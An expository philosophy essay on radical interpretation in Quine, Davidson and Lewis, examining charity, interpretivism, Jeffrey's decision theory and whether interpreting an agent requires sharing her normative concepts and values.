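# Radical interpretation and shared norms: can we attribute normative beliefs to agents whose concepts differ from ours?

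## What is radical interpretation, and what would it be to share norms with someone?

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what an agent believes, wants and means, starting with no knowledge of any of the three. Donald Davidson introduced the problem in 1973, building on a thought experiment that W. V. Quine published in 1960, and David Lewis recast it in 1974. The problem belongs to the philosophy of language and mind, but it also bears on ethics, because most philosophers who work on it think an interpreter can succeed only if she and the agent have a good deal in common. They disagree about what the two must share. Some require only consistent thinking, while others add shared values or shared moral concepts. If the more demanding views are right, we may be unable to interpret an agent whose moral ideas differ enough from ours, or such an agent may turn out to have no moral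 ideas at all.

### A speaker in the rain

Suppose an interpreter who knows no German, and has no one to translate it, meets a speaker who says "Es regnet" whenever rain starts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* uses this example, in which the interpreter's evidence is that the speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near her at that time. Holding a sentence true is the attitude a speaker has toward a sentence she would sincerely assert. Davidson thinks an interpreter can detect this attitude before knowing what the sentence means.

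Many pairs of meaning and belief fit the same record. The most obvious is that the sentence means that it is raining and the speaker believes that it is raining. But the sentence could also mean that it is snowing, if the speaker takes every shower for snow, or that the sky is clear, if she is always wrong about the sky. Any odd meaning can be matched with an odd belief, so watching the speaker on more rainy afternoons will not show which pair is right. The interpreter could work out the meaning from the belief, or the belief from the meaning, but she knows neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* reports that Davidson called holding true a "vector of two forces". The forces are meaning and belief, and the interpreter can observe only their combined effect.

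A speaker's desires make interpretation even harder, because people who want to deceive or flatter say things they do not believe. The interpreter therefore needs some idea of what the speaker wants before she can treat speech as evidence of belief.

Davidson took his solution from Frank Ramsey's decision theory. As Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, it requires a legitimate way of holding one factor fixed while solving for the other. Davidson holds beliefs fixed and justifies this by the principle of charity.

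### Quine, Davidson and Lewis

In Quine's radical translation, a linguist with no dictionary watches which sentences speakers assent to and dissent from, and compiles a manual that pairs their sentences with her own. For example, she might hear someone say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Quine concluded that rival manuals, one translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" and another as "undetached rabbit-part", would fit all the behaviour equally well, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

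The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that Davidson replaced translation with interpretation because a person can know that two foreign sentences translate each other without understanding either. His interpreter states the conditions under which each sentence is true. For example, "Es regnet" is true in the speaker's language if and only if it is raining. She needs a theory that yields such a statement for every sentence of the language from finitely many axioms about words and how they combine. Davidson borrowed the form of that theory from the logician Alfred Tarski.

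A statement of this kind can be true but useless as an interpretation, as with "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green", where both halves are true. The interpreter can rule it out only by looking at other sentences and finding that people use "Schnee" around snow and not around grass. So she tests a whole theory at once, adjusting the meanings and beliefs she attributes to speakers in light of each other until they fit together. Her evidence is how speakers behave around ordinary things such as rabbits and showers, whereas Quine considered behaviour only in relation to the stimulation of the speaker's senses.

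Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives his interpreter far more information. He imagines that we know nothing about the mind of a man named Karl but everything about him as a physical system: how every part of him moves, what light and sound he takes in, his physical history, and what causes what inside him. From these facts we are to solve for his beliefs and desires, both as we would express them and as he would, and for the meanings of his sentences. No real investigator could have such data, but this doesn't matter to Lewis, because he is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" and not how anyone could find out about Karl.

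The two problems therefore differ in kind. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* describes Davidson's as mainly epistemological and Lewis's as mainly metaphysical. It adds that Lewis's version covers agents without language, while on Davidson's view only speakers have attitudes. Lewis also thought that Davidson relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, and only then to ask what Karl's words mean. On this approach, Karl's running to bring in the washing when it rains counts for as much as his saying "Es regnet". In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later conceded that he had put the problem in "an unduly individualistic way": starting from the facts about Karl alone would be right if Karl were a unique being.

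### The principle of charity

Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, and Quine used a version of it before Davidson made it central. Davidson's version has two parts.

The first is coherence: the interpreter assumes that the speaker mostly reasons logically. If the speaker holds "Es regnet" true, she should not at the same time hold its denial true, and the interpreter can use this to start working out which of her words means "not".

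The second is correspondence. In the most basic cases, the interpreter takes the speaker's beliefs to be about the things that cause them, and to be largely correct. This rules out interpreting the woman as mistaking every shower for snow.

According to Verheggen's *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (2017), Davidson came to insist that charity aims to make the speaker intelligible, not to secure sameness of belief. Neither half of charity amounts to goodwill, and it isn't quite a rule of maximising agreement, although Davidson sometimes put it that way. Suppose a neighbour's hose drums on the roof one dry morning and the speaker, indoors, says "Es regnet". An interpreter bent on agreement would have to revise the meaning to cover hoses. A sensible interpreter would leave the meaning alone and ascribe a false belief, which anyone in that room would have formed. Verheggen also extends charity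 to the speaker's desires and patterns of preference, which the interpreter must find "reasonable and coherent". Those are two different demands, since a perfectly coherent set of desires can strike everyone else as mad.

Lewis is more helpful here because he states two principles where Davidson has one. His Rationalization Principle, which he spells out with decision theory, requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. His Principle of Charity goes further and requires us to represent Karl as "believing what he ought to believe, and desiring what he ought to desire". Lewis says we should judge this by our own standard, and defends that choice by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

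A crude version would give Karl our own beliefs and desires. Lewis's improved version makes allowance for Karl's different life. There must exist some inductive method *I* (a way of getting from evidence to beliefs) and some system of basic values *V* such that, approximately:

- *I*(our evidence) = our beliefs, and *I*(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs;
- *V*(our beliefs) = our desires, and *V*(Karl's beliefs) = Karl's desires.

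Karl may then disagree with us about almost everything, provided that we would have come to roughly the same views if we had had his evidence. The "approximately" matters because training can change a person's methods and basic values as well as his opinions. Lewis's examples are learning to beware of hasty generalisation and learning to like raw eel. Even so, this kind of charity, unlike Rationalization, builds shared values into the method.

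Davidson and Lewis both accepted that the principles of interpretation leave some indeterminacy. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. Lewis tolerated less indeterminacy. He granted some about the parts of sentences, and some where no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good. But if anyone proved that two quite different accounts of Karl's beliefs and desires could both fit every constraint perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. That view gives philosophers a motive to keep adding constraints, and a requirement of shared values is an obvious candidate.

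### Finding out what someone thinks, and what thinking is

Charity may be excellent advice for interpreters. But even if nobody could ever understand the rain speaker without assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right, nothing would follow about what she believes. She might have chaotic beliefs that every interpreter will fail to recover, just as a locked diary has contents whether or not anyone finds the key.

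Interpretivism turns the advice into a claim about minds. It holds that to have a belief or desire *is* to be correctly interpretable as having it. If that is so, and if a correct interpretation must find a good deal of coherence, then a creature with no coherence has no beliefs. Davidson often draws conclusions of this sort, arguing from the interpreter's method that beliefs are mostly true and that only creatures who communicate can think.

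Ellis distinguishes interpretivism (he calls it "constitutive interpretationism") from the weaker claim that someone believes a thing if and only if she is interpretable as believing it. The weaker claim could be true just because a fully informed interpreter would never miss a belief, even if believing something does not consist in being interpretable as believing it. Similarly, a perfect thermometer reads 20 degrees if and only if the air is at 20 degrees, but the air's temperature does not consist in the reading. We could not be confident that the interpreter would succeed with every possible mind, however strange, unless we already had some reason to think that minds are by nature open to interpretation.

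Ellis cannot find that reason in Davidson. Many philosophers think of beliefs as inner states that are usually rational but need not be, and that require no audience. Ellis searches Davidson's papers for an argument against this view and reports that the little justification he finds itself relies on interpretation. He concludes only that Davidson starts from interpretivism, not that it is false. Verheggen reads the thought experiment as constitutive from the outset, because Davidson's question was always what it is for words to mean what they do. But she too says that it rests on an assumption, that meaning is essentially public, and she looks to Davidson's later work on triangulation (two agents responding to each other and to a common cause) to vindicate that assumption.

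Lewis instead thinks that our common-sense theory of persons implicitly defines "belief" and "desire", much as a scientific theory defines its terms. A set of states counts as Karl's beliefs and desires only if it more or less obeys the theory's principles, so Karl might turn out to have no beliefs at all. Lewis's view avoids Timothy Williamson's complaint that Davidson lets a creature have attitudes only where we could have evidence of them. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* illustrates what is wrong with such a limit: it would be absurd to deny that a bee perceives ultraviolet colours just because our own eyes cannot detect them. Lewis's interpreter has all the physical evidence there is, so the attitudes a creature can have do not depend on what human senses can detect.

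Much still depends on which platitudes go into the definition. If they include only the platitude that people act sensibly given what they believe and want, an alien morality does not prevent an agent from having a mind. If they also include the platitude that people want roughly what they ought to want, an agent whose values differ enough from ours does not have beliefs and desires in Lewis's sense. Lewis's qualifier "more or less" does not settle how large that difference must be.

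### Normative concepts and normative beliefs

A normative concept is one that we use to say what people ought to do, believe or feel, or what is good or bad. A normative belief is a belief whose content includes such a concept. The rain speaker's belief that it is raining is not normative, but her belief that she ought to bring in her neighbour's washing is. Having that belief is different from wanting to bring the washing in, and from bringing it in out of habit. She may believe that she ought to bring it in without wanting to, or bring it in gladly without having any view about whether she ought to.

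The word "ought" does not reliably identify these beliefs. In *Beyond Normativity*, Finlay (2024) distinguishes a mundane use of the word from a special one. In chess you ought not to lose your queen early, but a person who does not care about chess can ignore this without any failing. The special use, which interests moral philosophers, has more authority. Finlay's central example is the first-person judgement "I ought to do this" that ends deliberation and produces an intention or an action. Philosophers have tried to isolate the special use with other words, such as "reasons", "fitting" and "matters", but Finlay argues that each of these also has a mundane use.

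They also disagree about what makes such a thought special. On one view, it is that the thought is about a distinctive kind of fact or property. On the other, it is the thought's motivational role in the thinker's psychology. An interpreter who held the first view would look for what the speaker's word is true of, while one who held the second would look for what happens once the speaker has accepted a sentence containing it. Defining a normative belief by its content does not settle the disagreement, since the concept in that content might be normative because of either its subject matter or its motivational role.

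Normative concepts also differ in how much they describe. Thin concepts, such as right, wrong and ought, evaluate but describe very little. Thick concepts, such as cruel and courageous, do both. Someone who hears that an act was cruel learns that it probably involved suffering and somebody's indifference to it, but would learn almost nothing about what took place from hearing only that it was wrong. Thick words should be easier for an interpreter to start with, since a recognisable sort of act prompts them, somewhat as rain prompts "Es regnet". The correspondence half of charity helps her much less with a thin word, because people call acts as varied as lies, thefts and missed funerals wrong, and another community's list may be quite different.

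### Four ways of sharing norms

"You cannot interpret people unless you share their norms" can mean at least four things.

| What two agents share | A case of sharing it | A case of not sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of rationality | Each gives up a belief on seeing that it contradicts another that she is surer of | One happily believes both that it is raining and that it is not |
| Desires | Both want the harvest to survive | One wants rain for it, and the other hopes that it fails |
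| Normative concepts | Both can think of an act as wrong, though they argue about which acts are | One has no thought of any act as wrong |
| Normative beliefs | Both think it wrong to leave a neighbour's washing in the rain | One thinks it wrong, and the other thinks it perfectly all right |

"Rules of rationality" here means rules of consistency among a person's own attitudes, which philosophers call structural rationality. Substantive rationality requires much more, because it involves responding to the reasons there really are. Two agents share the rules of structural rationality if both conform to them, even if neither has an opinion about them. Shared normative beliefs require shared normative concepts, because nobody can believe that an act is wrong without a concept of wrongness. But people can share the concept without sharing the belief, as they do when they argue over whether an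 act is wrong. Shared desires don't require shared normative beliefs, since a dog and its owner may both want the door open even if the dog has no view on whether doors ought to be open.

Suppose the rain speaker wants only to get as wet as possible. She prefers a downpour to drizzle and drizzle to dry air, so she prefers a downpour to dry air. When clouds gather in the west, she expects rain there and walks west. When the wind turns, she revises her expectation and changes direction. Her language has words for weather, places and amounts, but none for what anyone ought to do. She does not think that getting wet is good, or that people with umbrellas are making a mistake. An interpreter who wants only to stay dry could explain nearly everything the rain speaker does. The two would share the rules of rationality, but no desires, normative concepts or normative beliefs.

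Some philosophers would object that to want something is to see it as good, so the rain-lover has at least one normative concept. They would have to say what this extra thought explains, since her beliefs about the weather and her liking for water seem to explain everything she does. Even if they are right, she shares neither the interpreter's desires nor the interpreter's view of what is good.

Davidson wrote, in a line that Lewis quotes, that we try to find the other person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The rain-lover is consistent, and she believes truths about the weather. It is unclear whether she loves the good, partly because the phrase could mean wanting what we want or thinking good what we think good, and she does neither. An interpreter who follows Lewis's Principle of Charity therefore has some reason to doubt this reading of her and to look for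 a more familiar motive (perhaps she is feverish, or wants to be clean), whereas one who follows only the Rationalization Principle has no such reason.

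## How much can an interpreter learn by assuming only that an agent is consistent?

The rain-lover is easy to understand once we know that she wants to get wet and that her words are about the weather. A radical interpreter knows neither at the start. An interpreter who follows only Lewis's Rationalization Principle assumes that the woman's beliefs, desires and actions fit together, but nothing about what she believes or desires. Davidson thought that an interpreter could learn a lot from this assumption, though it seems to give her very little to go on.

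### Working out beliefs from preferences

Davidson sets out his method in "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action", a 1980 essay collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He starts from decision theory, which treats a choice as depending on both how good the agent thinks the outcomes are and how likely she thinks they are. Someone who turns down a bet on a horse may not care for the prize, or may not expect the horse to win. Ramsey found a way to separate the two. Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning a prize if a coin lands heads and winning it if the coin lands tails. If she doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands, she must think heads and tails equally likely, and the interpreter can use the coin to build further bets that measure how much she values other things.

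But an experimenter who offers bets has to describe them, and he assumes that his subject understands the description as he does, which a radical interpreter cannot assume. Davidson therefore takes as evidence which of two sentences an agent would rather have true, when the interpreter does not yet know what either sentence means. The interpreter might learn, for example, that the rain-lover would rather "Es wird regnen" were true than "Es wird schneien". Davidson had earlier relied on which sentences a speaker holds true, but he came to think this too crude, because an interpreter also needs to know how confident the speaker is. If the speaker's confidence in one sentence rises whenever her confidence in another does, she may count the second as evidence for the first, which is a clue to what both mean.

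Bets are no use here, since nobody can tell that a speaker takes a sentence to describe a bet without already understanding a good deal of her language. Davidson turned instead to the version of decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, which needs only preferences among propositions, and he replaced the propositions with uninterpreted sentences. Write P(s) for the agent's degree of belief in a sentence s, and des(s) for how desirable she finds its being true. If she gives no chance to s and t both being true, and some chance to at least one of them, then according to Jeffrey's central axiom:

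des(s or t) = [P(s) × des(s) + P(t) × des(t)] ÷ [P(s) + P(t)]

In other words, the desirability of "s or t" is an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each sentence is. Now let the two sentences be A and not-A. Their probabilities add up to 1, and "A or not-A" is a tautology. Nobody has anything to gain or lose from the truth of a tautology, so Jeffrey sets its desirability at 0. The axiom then becomes:

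0 = P(A) × des(A) + (1 − P(A)) × des(not-A)

P(A) = −des(not-A) ÷ [des(A) − des(not-A)]

Suppose that "Es wird regnen" has a desirability of 3 for the rain-lover and its negation has a desirability of −1. Then P(A) = 1 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.25. Her zero point already allows for the chance of rain, so a dry day, which she mostly expects, is only slightly worse than zero. If she rated the negation at −3, she would have to think rain as likely as not. The interpreter can calculate these probabilities before learning that the sentence is about rain.

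She observes only which sentences the woman ranks above which, not the numbers 3 and −1. But these rankings can still reveal which sentences the woman thinks more likely. Suppose the woman is equally keen on two sentences, prefers both to a tautology, and would mind more if the second were false than if the first were. The formula then implies that the woman thinks the first less likely than the second. Davidson argues that, with enough sentences to compare, the interpreter can build a scale of probabilities in this way and then work out the desirabilities.

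The resulting scale is not quite unique. We can multiply each sentence's probability by 1 + des/10, where des is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. "Es wird regnen" then has a probability of 0.325 and a desirability of about 2.3, but the averaging rule still holds and all the woman's rankings stay the same, as long as every sentence's original desirability was above −10. Davidson does not mind this. He compares it to the way an interpreter can change the meanings she gives to a speaker's words if she makes compensating changes to the beliefs she attributes to the speaker.

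So far the interpreter has needed to recognise the word for "not", since the formula compares a sentence with its negation. Davidson uses preferences to identify the logical words too. The formula implies that an agent cannot prefer both a sentence and its negation to a tautology, or prefer a tautology to both. Davidson rewrites this rule using only the Sheffer stroke, a connective that means "not both" and can be used to define "not", "and", "or" and the rest. For instance, "not both s and s" means "not s". He then shows that if a connective obeys the rewritten rule for all sentences, and the agent is not indifferent to everything, the connective must mean "not both". The proof assumes that the truth of the joined sentence depends only on the truth of its parts.

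By this stage the interpreter knows how confident the speaker is of every sentence, how much the speaker wants it to be true, and which of the speaker's words mean "not" and "and". Yet, as Davidson points out, the interpreter has still not interpreted one complete sentence. To do that, she has to look at what is going on around the speaker, as she did with "Es regnet", and so rely on the correspondence half of charity. In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer explains that the interpreter has to do this because coherence alone does not rule out even bizarre contents.

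Davidson wanted to show that an interpreter could in principle work out beliefs, desires and meanings together without taking any of them for granted. He did not think that people actually understand each other this way. His interpreter's subject is also more orderly than real people, whose choices seldom fit decision theory perfectly, although Davidson adds that they seldom depart from it absurdly either.

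### Norms that no thinker can wholly lack

Davidson thinks that everyone already subscribes to the principles of decision theory, which would give an interpreter a reason to expect a stranger to obey them. He imagines arguing with someone who is looking for a house to rent. She prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, because each time the extra space seems worth the extra money. But she prefers the small house to the large one because that difference in rent is too big. When he objects that her preferences are inconsistent, she answers that those are his standards, not hers. Davidson decides that he was wrong to try to make her accept the principles, because she already subscribes to them and would be going against her own principles if she violated them.

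He takes the same view of basic logic, the requirement of total evidence (that we should believe the hypothesis best supported by all our evidence), and the principle of continence (that we should do what we judge best, all things considered).

His argument depends on how beliefs get their content. Someone who believes it is about to rain and wants to stay dry will tend to pick up an umbrella. If she also believes that whenever it rains it pours, she will expect it to pour. Without enough of these connections, we would have no reason to call her state a belief about rain. So if someone broke the rules of consistency everywhere, there would be nothing in particular that she thought, and she would not even count as an irrational thinker. According to Lillehammer, the less coherent an agent's attitudes are, the less determinate it is what she thinks.

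This is a good argument that a thinker must be consistent to some extent, but a weaker one for any particular norm on Davidson's list. A person who always ignored evidence more than a month old would violate the requirement of total evidence, but her beliefs would still have many connections to each other and to the world, and we could probably tell what they were. Davidson partly admits this when he says that there is no definite list of basic principles, and that it would be a mistake to worry about whether he has drawn the line in just the right place.

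People do sometimes break these rules, but Davidson doesn't count every mistake as a breach, since even an enormous mistake need not be irrational. He once walked into his neighbour's house in Princeton, thinking it was his own. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought it kind of her, and when he saw strange furniture, he supposed his own wife had bought it. He doesn't consider the belief that he was at home irrational in itself. If anything was irrational, it was continuing to invent far-fetched explanations when, by his own standards, he should have considered another hypothesis.

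Davidson gives clearer examples. He describes staying up late to argue about politics with a friend, although he was not enjoying it and knew that neither of them would change his mind. His friend's opinions exasperated him, which gave him a reason to go on, but he thought he had better reasons to stop. In self-deception, which is odder still, a man may believe that he is bald and, partly because that belief is painful, also believe that he is not. Davidson accepts that someone can hold both beliefs, but he denies that anyone could believe the plain contradiction "I am bald and I am not bald" while seeing that it is a contradiction. The man must therefore somehow keep the two beliefs apart.

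To explain how people can be irrational, Davidson divides the mind into overlapping parts, each more consistent than the whole. A wish in one part can then cause a belief in another without being a reason for it, as can happen between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, and you come in to look at it, my wish caused your action but was not your reason for it. An irrational person is therefore still partly consistent, and an interpreter can use that consistency to understand her. But the interpreter now has a new problem, because she may explain a strange action either by a strange desire or by an ordinary desire that the agent pursues badly. Anyone who tries to infer the preferences of a machine that reasons poorly may face the same problem.

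Davidson does not claim that every thinker believes she ought to be consistent. He calls his own word "subscribe" misleading, because agents are in no position to decide whether to accept such basic norms. He says that having a principle like the requirement of total evidence consists mainly in thinking in accordance with it, which a person can do without being aware of the principle or able to state it. Most children speak grammatically before they have any opinions about grammar. Likewise, the rain-lover revises her forecast when the wind turns, but she need not have any view about how she ought to reason.

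Davidson's "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) describes the weak-willed person as someone who holds that he ought to act on his best judgement but fails to do so, and it allows that a person might not hold this principle at all. A few years later, Davidson decided that the question of whether someone accepts norms this basic cannot arise. The later view suits the rain-lover better, but the principle of continence still fits her awkwardly, because it concerns what an agent judges to be *better*. If she makes no such judgements, she can't act against them, so she conforms to the principle only in the sense that she never breaks it. Perhaps she really conforms to a similar norm of acting on one's strongest overall preference.

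Timothy Schroeder objects that Davidson's theory of mind is not normative, since it implies that believers *are* mostly rational but not that they *ought* to be. In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) grants this about believers but replies that Davidson's norm applies to interpreters, who ought to choose the interpretation that makes an agent most intelligible. Even if Curry is right, an agent can meet all of Davidson's requirements for being a thinker without having any normative beliefs about reasoning.

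### Why consistency is too weak

Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, considers a theory on which knowing everything a perfectly consistent agent does and experiences would be enough for an interpreter to settle what she believes and wants. On this theory, the correct interpretation is the one that comes closest to meeting four conditions: the agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, she revises them properly in light of experience, her desires for means fit her desires for ends, and she does what she most wants to do among the things she thinks she can do.

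Williams reports Lewis's argument that this theory cannot work. For any sensible interpretation of the agent, there is a second one that agrees with it about her attitudes to everything inside a bubble around her in space and time. But on the second interpretation, she has no opinion about anything outside the bubble and does not care what happens there. This interpretation meets all the conditions too. Lewis only sketched the argument, and Williams worked it out in an earlier paper, *Representational scepticism*.

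Jeffrey's formula illustrates how this is possible. Suppose a woman posts some money to her sister in Hamburg. On the sensible interpretation, she thinks it 90% likely to arrive, and posting it has a desirability of 10 if it arrives and −10 if it gets lost. Posting it is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 to her. On the bubble interpretation, she thinks the money as likely to get lost as to arrive, and posting it has a desirability of 8 either way, which gives 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. If staying at home is worth 2 on both interpretations, both explain equally well why she walks to the postbox. But the second replaces her concern for her sister with a brute liking for posting envelopes. Later news from Hamburg won't help the interpreter choose, because a letter or phone call has to reach the woman inside the bubble, where the two interpretations agree.

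If the interpreter asked the woman, she would say that she hopes the money arrives. But Lewis wants to settle Karl's attitudes before asking what his words mean, so for him her answer is just one more thing she does inside the bubble. Davidson may be better placed, because he relies heavily on speech. His interpreter learns what "money" and "arrive" mean from conversations about nearby things, and can then work out what the woman means when she uses the same words about Hamburg. This assumes that her words mean the same outside the bubble as inside it, which is surely true, but the interpreter did not learn it by assuming that she is consistent.

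We are sure that the bubble interpretation is wrong, but a theory that requires only consistency gives us no grounds for rejecting it. Such a theory also allows wild initial beliefs. As Williams notes, someone with strange enough ones could go through an ordinary day and consistently conclude that the world will explode tomorrow. Lewis and Williams favour also requiring that a correct interpretation make the agent reasonable.

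### Do people attribute beliefs by a single standard?

Davidson, Lewis and Williams disagree about which standard makes an interpretation correct, but all assume there is one. Curry denies this. In his example, a priest and a deacon discuss a parishioner who attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but has told her Bible-study group that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". They agree about everything she says, does, thinks and feels. The deacon thinks the faithful accept doctrine with docility, so he concludes she disbelieves in the resurrection. The priest thinks thoughtful participation in the life of the Church is the surest sign of belief, so he concludes she believes in it. On Curry's view, both may be right, each by his own model of what it is to believe such a thing.

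Curry collects much evidence that people's models of belief differ. People in cultures with few words for mental states appear to use coarser models, and people in collectivist cultures are less likely to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots. Within one culture, people model the beliefs of their own group in more detail than those of outsiders. They also attribute beliefs for many purposes besides understanding someone, such as predicting what she will do, judging her, getting her to conform, or impressing friends.

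Curry argues that interpretivists therefore face a dilemma. They can deny that norms of interpretation play any part in what it is to have a belief, but then what someone believes is relative to the attributor's model. Or they can insist that such norms do play a part, but then they must admit several, such as one for prediction and another for regulating conduct, and what someone believes will vary with the attributor's purpose. Either way, there may be no single answer to what the parishioner believes. Curry prefers the first option and accepts its consequence. If the deacon adopts the priest's model, it becomes true, relative to the deacon, that the parishioner believes in the resurrection, although nothing about her has changed and the deacon was not mistaken before.

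The best reply is that the dilemma leaves out an option. Interpretivism ties belief to *correct* interpretation, and an interpretation's correctness need not depend on anybody's practice. Williams treats interpretations as abstract assignments of attitudes to an agent, and asks which best accounts for how she is disposed to act, given her experience. That question would have an answer even if nobody had ever tried to interpret her. On this view, Curry's evidence is about how people use the word "believes" and how they judge one another. Curry says that ideal interpretations settle at most which models people ought to adopt, not which models actually fix what someone believes. But this assumes that attributors' models fix beliefs, which Williams would deny.

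The parishioner is also a less troubling case than she looks. Davidson's method would give her some degree of belief in the resurrection, perhaps 0.55, along with her other attitudes to the Church and its creed. If the priest and the deacon both accepted that description, they could disagree only about how much confidence, or what sort of commitment, counts as "belief". Curry comes close to conceding this when he allows that the two men might build the same detailed model of her, and agree that she is sceptical but reverent, yet still classify her differently. He also allows that social pressure makes most people's models of belief much alike, so such conflicts are unusual.

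However, the reply depends heavily on what "best" means. If the interpretation that best accounts for an agent were the most consistent one, the sensible interpretation and the bubble interpretation would be equally good, and there would be no fact about whether the woman at the postbox cares what happens to her sister.

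## Must an interpreter and an agent share values?

Most people would reject the bubble interpretation of the woman at the postbox because it is normal to care whether a sister gets her money, and very odd to like posting envelopes for its own sake. They are judging the woman's desires by their own. Davidson thinks that every interpreter has to do this, and concludes that nobody who has desires can have values wholly unlike ours, and that judgements about what is good are true or false in much the same way as judgements about the weather.

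### Davidson's argument

Davidson sets out the argument in three essays, "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values" (1986) and "The Objectivity of Values" (1995). He uses "evaluation" for any pro-attitude, from wanting a drink to thinking that one has a duty. Put together, the essays argue as follows:

1. A desire is for one thing and not another because of what causes it and how it fits with the agent's other desires and beliefs.
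2. To say what someone desires, an interpreter has to use sentences of her own, and what those sentences mean depends on the part they play in her own thoughts and wants.
3. She can therefore find the pattern in an agent's desires only by starting from what she herself finds desirable, and supposing that the same things make the agent want much what they make her want.
4. An agent has no desires beyond those that a correct interpretation could find.
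5. So any agent with desires shares many basic values with those who could interpret her.
6. Two people disagree about the value of something only if they are evaluating the same thing, and the same features of it. An interpreter can establish this only if the two share many other values.
7. So disagreement about value makes sense only against a background of shared values.

Premise 4 restates interpretivism. To see how premise 3 works, suppose that a speaker snatches her hand from a hot stove and shouts. The interpreter would want the burning to stop if it were her hand, so she supposes that the speaker wants this too, and tries out a translation of the shout on that basis. Davidson calls this a presumption, and says that other considerations often override it. The interpreter also has to keep the speaker's preferences consistent, so she may end up attributing a wish that she finds hateful.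 Davidson distinguishes this from the moral advice to look for generous interpretations of other people's motives, since we can follow that advice only once we know roughly what they want.

In his 1986 essay, Davidson applies the idea to a puzzle in economics. The owner of a house is choosing between two buyers, and judges that one wants it more than the other does. It is hard to say what makes this judgement true. We can double every number on one buyer's scale of desirability without changing any prediction of what he will do, so his behaviour does not seem to show how strong his desires are compared with anybody else's. Davidson accepts that the comparison explains nothing extra. But he argues that the owner had to use her own values to work out what each buyer wanted, so she had a basis for comparing them before she asked which one wanted the house more. He offers no formula for hard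 cases, and it isn't obvious that a basis for identifying what two people want is also a basis for comparing how strongly they want it.

Premise 6 is easier to accept. Imagine two fishing villages, one northern and one southern. People in both avoid pain, want food for themselves and their children, and give up plans they see are self-defeating. But they disagree about punishment. The northerners think that a thief ought to suffer about as much as he made others suffer, even if no good comes of it. The southerners think that punishing anyone is wrong unless it prevents further harm. A southerner who sees a flogging in the north can tell that it is a punishment only because she assumes that the northerners think pain is bad. If they thought pain was good, she would have to call the flogging a reward, so the villages can disagree about punishment only because they agree about pain.

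Premise 3 is more doubtful. The rain-lover's interpreter shares none of her desires, yet could probably discover them by watching her leave every shelter and stay out longest in the heaviest rain. The interpreter must assume more than consistency, or she will have no reason to reject bubble interpretations. But perhaps she need only assume that people's concerns do not stop at an arbitrary boundary in space, which is much weaker than assuming that they want roughly what she wants. Davidson could answer that the rain-lover is a sketch and not a person, and that anyone with a full range of human beliefs would share many of our wants. That may well be so, but Davidson insists that his presumption is a necessary condition of correct interpretation and not an empirical claim, so he cannot rest it on what human beings happen to be like.

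### Would informed people agree?

In "The Objectivity of Values", Davidson goes further and expects that people who fully understood one another and were right about all the non-evaluative facts would agree in their basic values. He calls the values people would have in those conditions "enlightened".

The claim leaves room for much variety. Lillehammer points out that one person may want ice cream and another pickled eels without their disagreeing about what either should have. Davidson also accepts that what is right depends on the circumstances. It may be right to hand a weapon to a man whom thieves are attacking and wrong to hand it to a deranged man who means to kill himself, just as "It's raining" can be true in one town and false in the next. He even thinks that sound moral principles can conflict, so that a man may be obliged both to stay with his sick mother and to join the resistance.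 But he denies that the truth of a value judgement depends on who makes it.

Lillehammer takes "basic" to mean central to making sense of a person at all, and finds two ways of reading the claim. On one reading, it means only that people who disagree must already agree about something, which would leave most moral disputes unresolved. Communists, liberals and the Taliban all believe in justice, but this shared belief is of little help to them without some way of settling what justice requires.

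Alternatively, Davidson may mean that informed people would agree about much else. Lillehammer calls the reasoning for this the argument from criteria. Anyone who can use a value concept accepts certain criteria for applying it. If two people seem to disagree about whether an act was cruel, either they mean different things by "cruel" or one of them is wrong about whether the act meets the criteria. A mistake about that is ignorance of some non-evaluative fact, such as whether the victim was in pain. So people who shared the concept and knew all such facts would agree. Davidson reasons in much this way when he says that a difference we cannot explain by ignorance or confusion is a sign that we have interpreted somebody badly, rather than a genuine disagreement. The argument does not rely on charity, so a philosopher who rejected interpretivism could still accept it.

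Susan Hurley developed Davidson's approach in *Natural Reasons* (1989), to which Gopal Sreenivasan later replied. Lillehammer considers hers the most comprehensive version because it extends to ethical, political and legal reasoning. Many different desires could fit a person's behaviour, and Hurley uses values to decide which are eligible, meaning that a correct interpretation could attribute them. But she places these constraints at the level of "pro tanto intelligibility, not correctness". A pro tanto reason counts for something, though other reasons may outweigh it. On this version, an interpreter and an agent must recognise many of the same considerations as reasons, but they need not agree about which should win when reasons conflict. For example, the southern visitor has to see that a northern judge is weighing suffering against what the offender deserves, but she can still think his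 sentence appalling.

### From wanting something to thinking it good

The numbered argument concerns values in Davidson's broad sense, which includes simple wants, and shared wants do not guarantee shared judgements about what is good. We could close this gap by identifying wanting poverty to end with judging that it would be desirable for poverty to end. Davidson calls this the simplest view but does not quite adopt it. He thinks that wanting something and judging it desirable can hardly be entirely independent, but he also says that no simple connection holds between our preferences and our moral judgements. Wants and judgements do sometimes diverge, as when he stayed up late arguing about politics and wanted to go on but judged that it would be better to stop.

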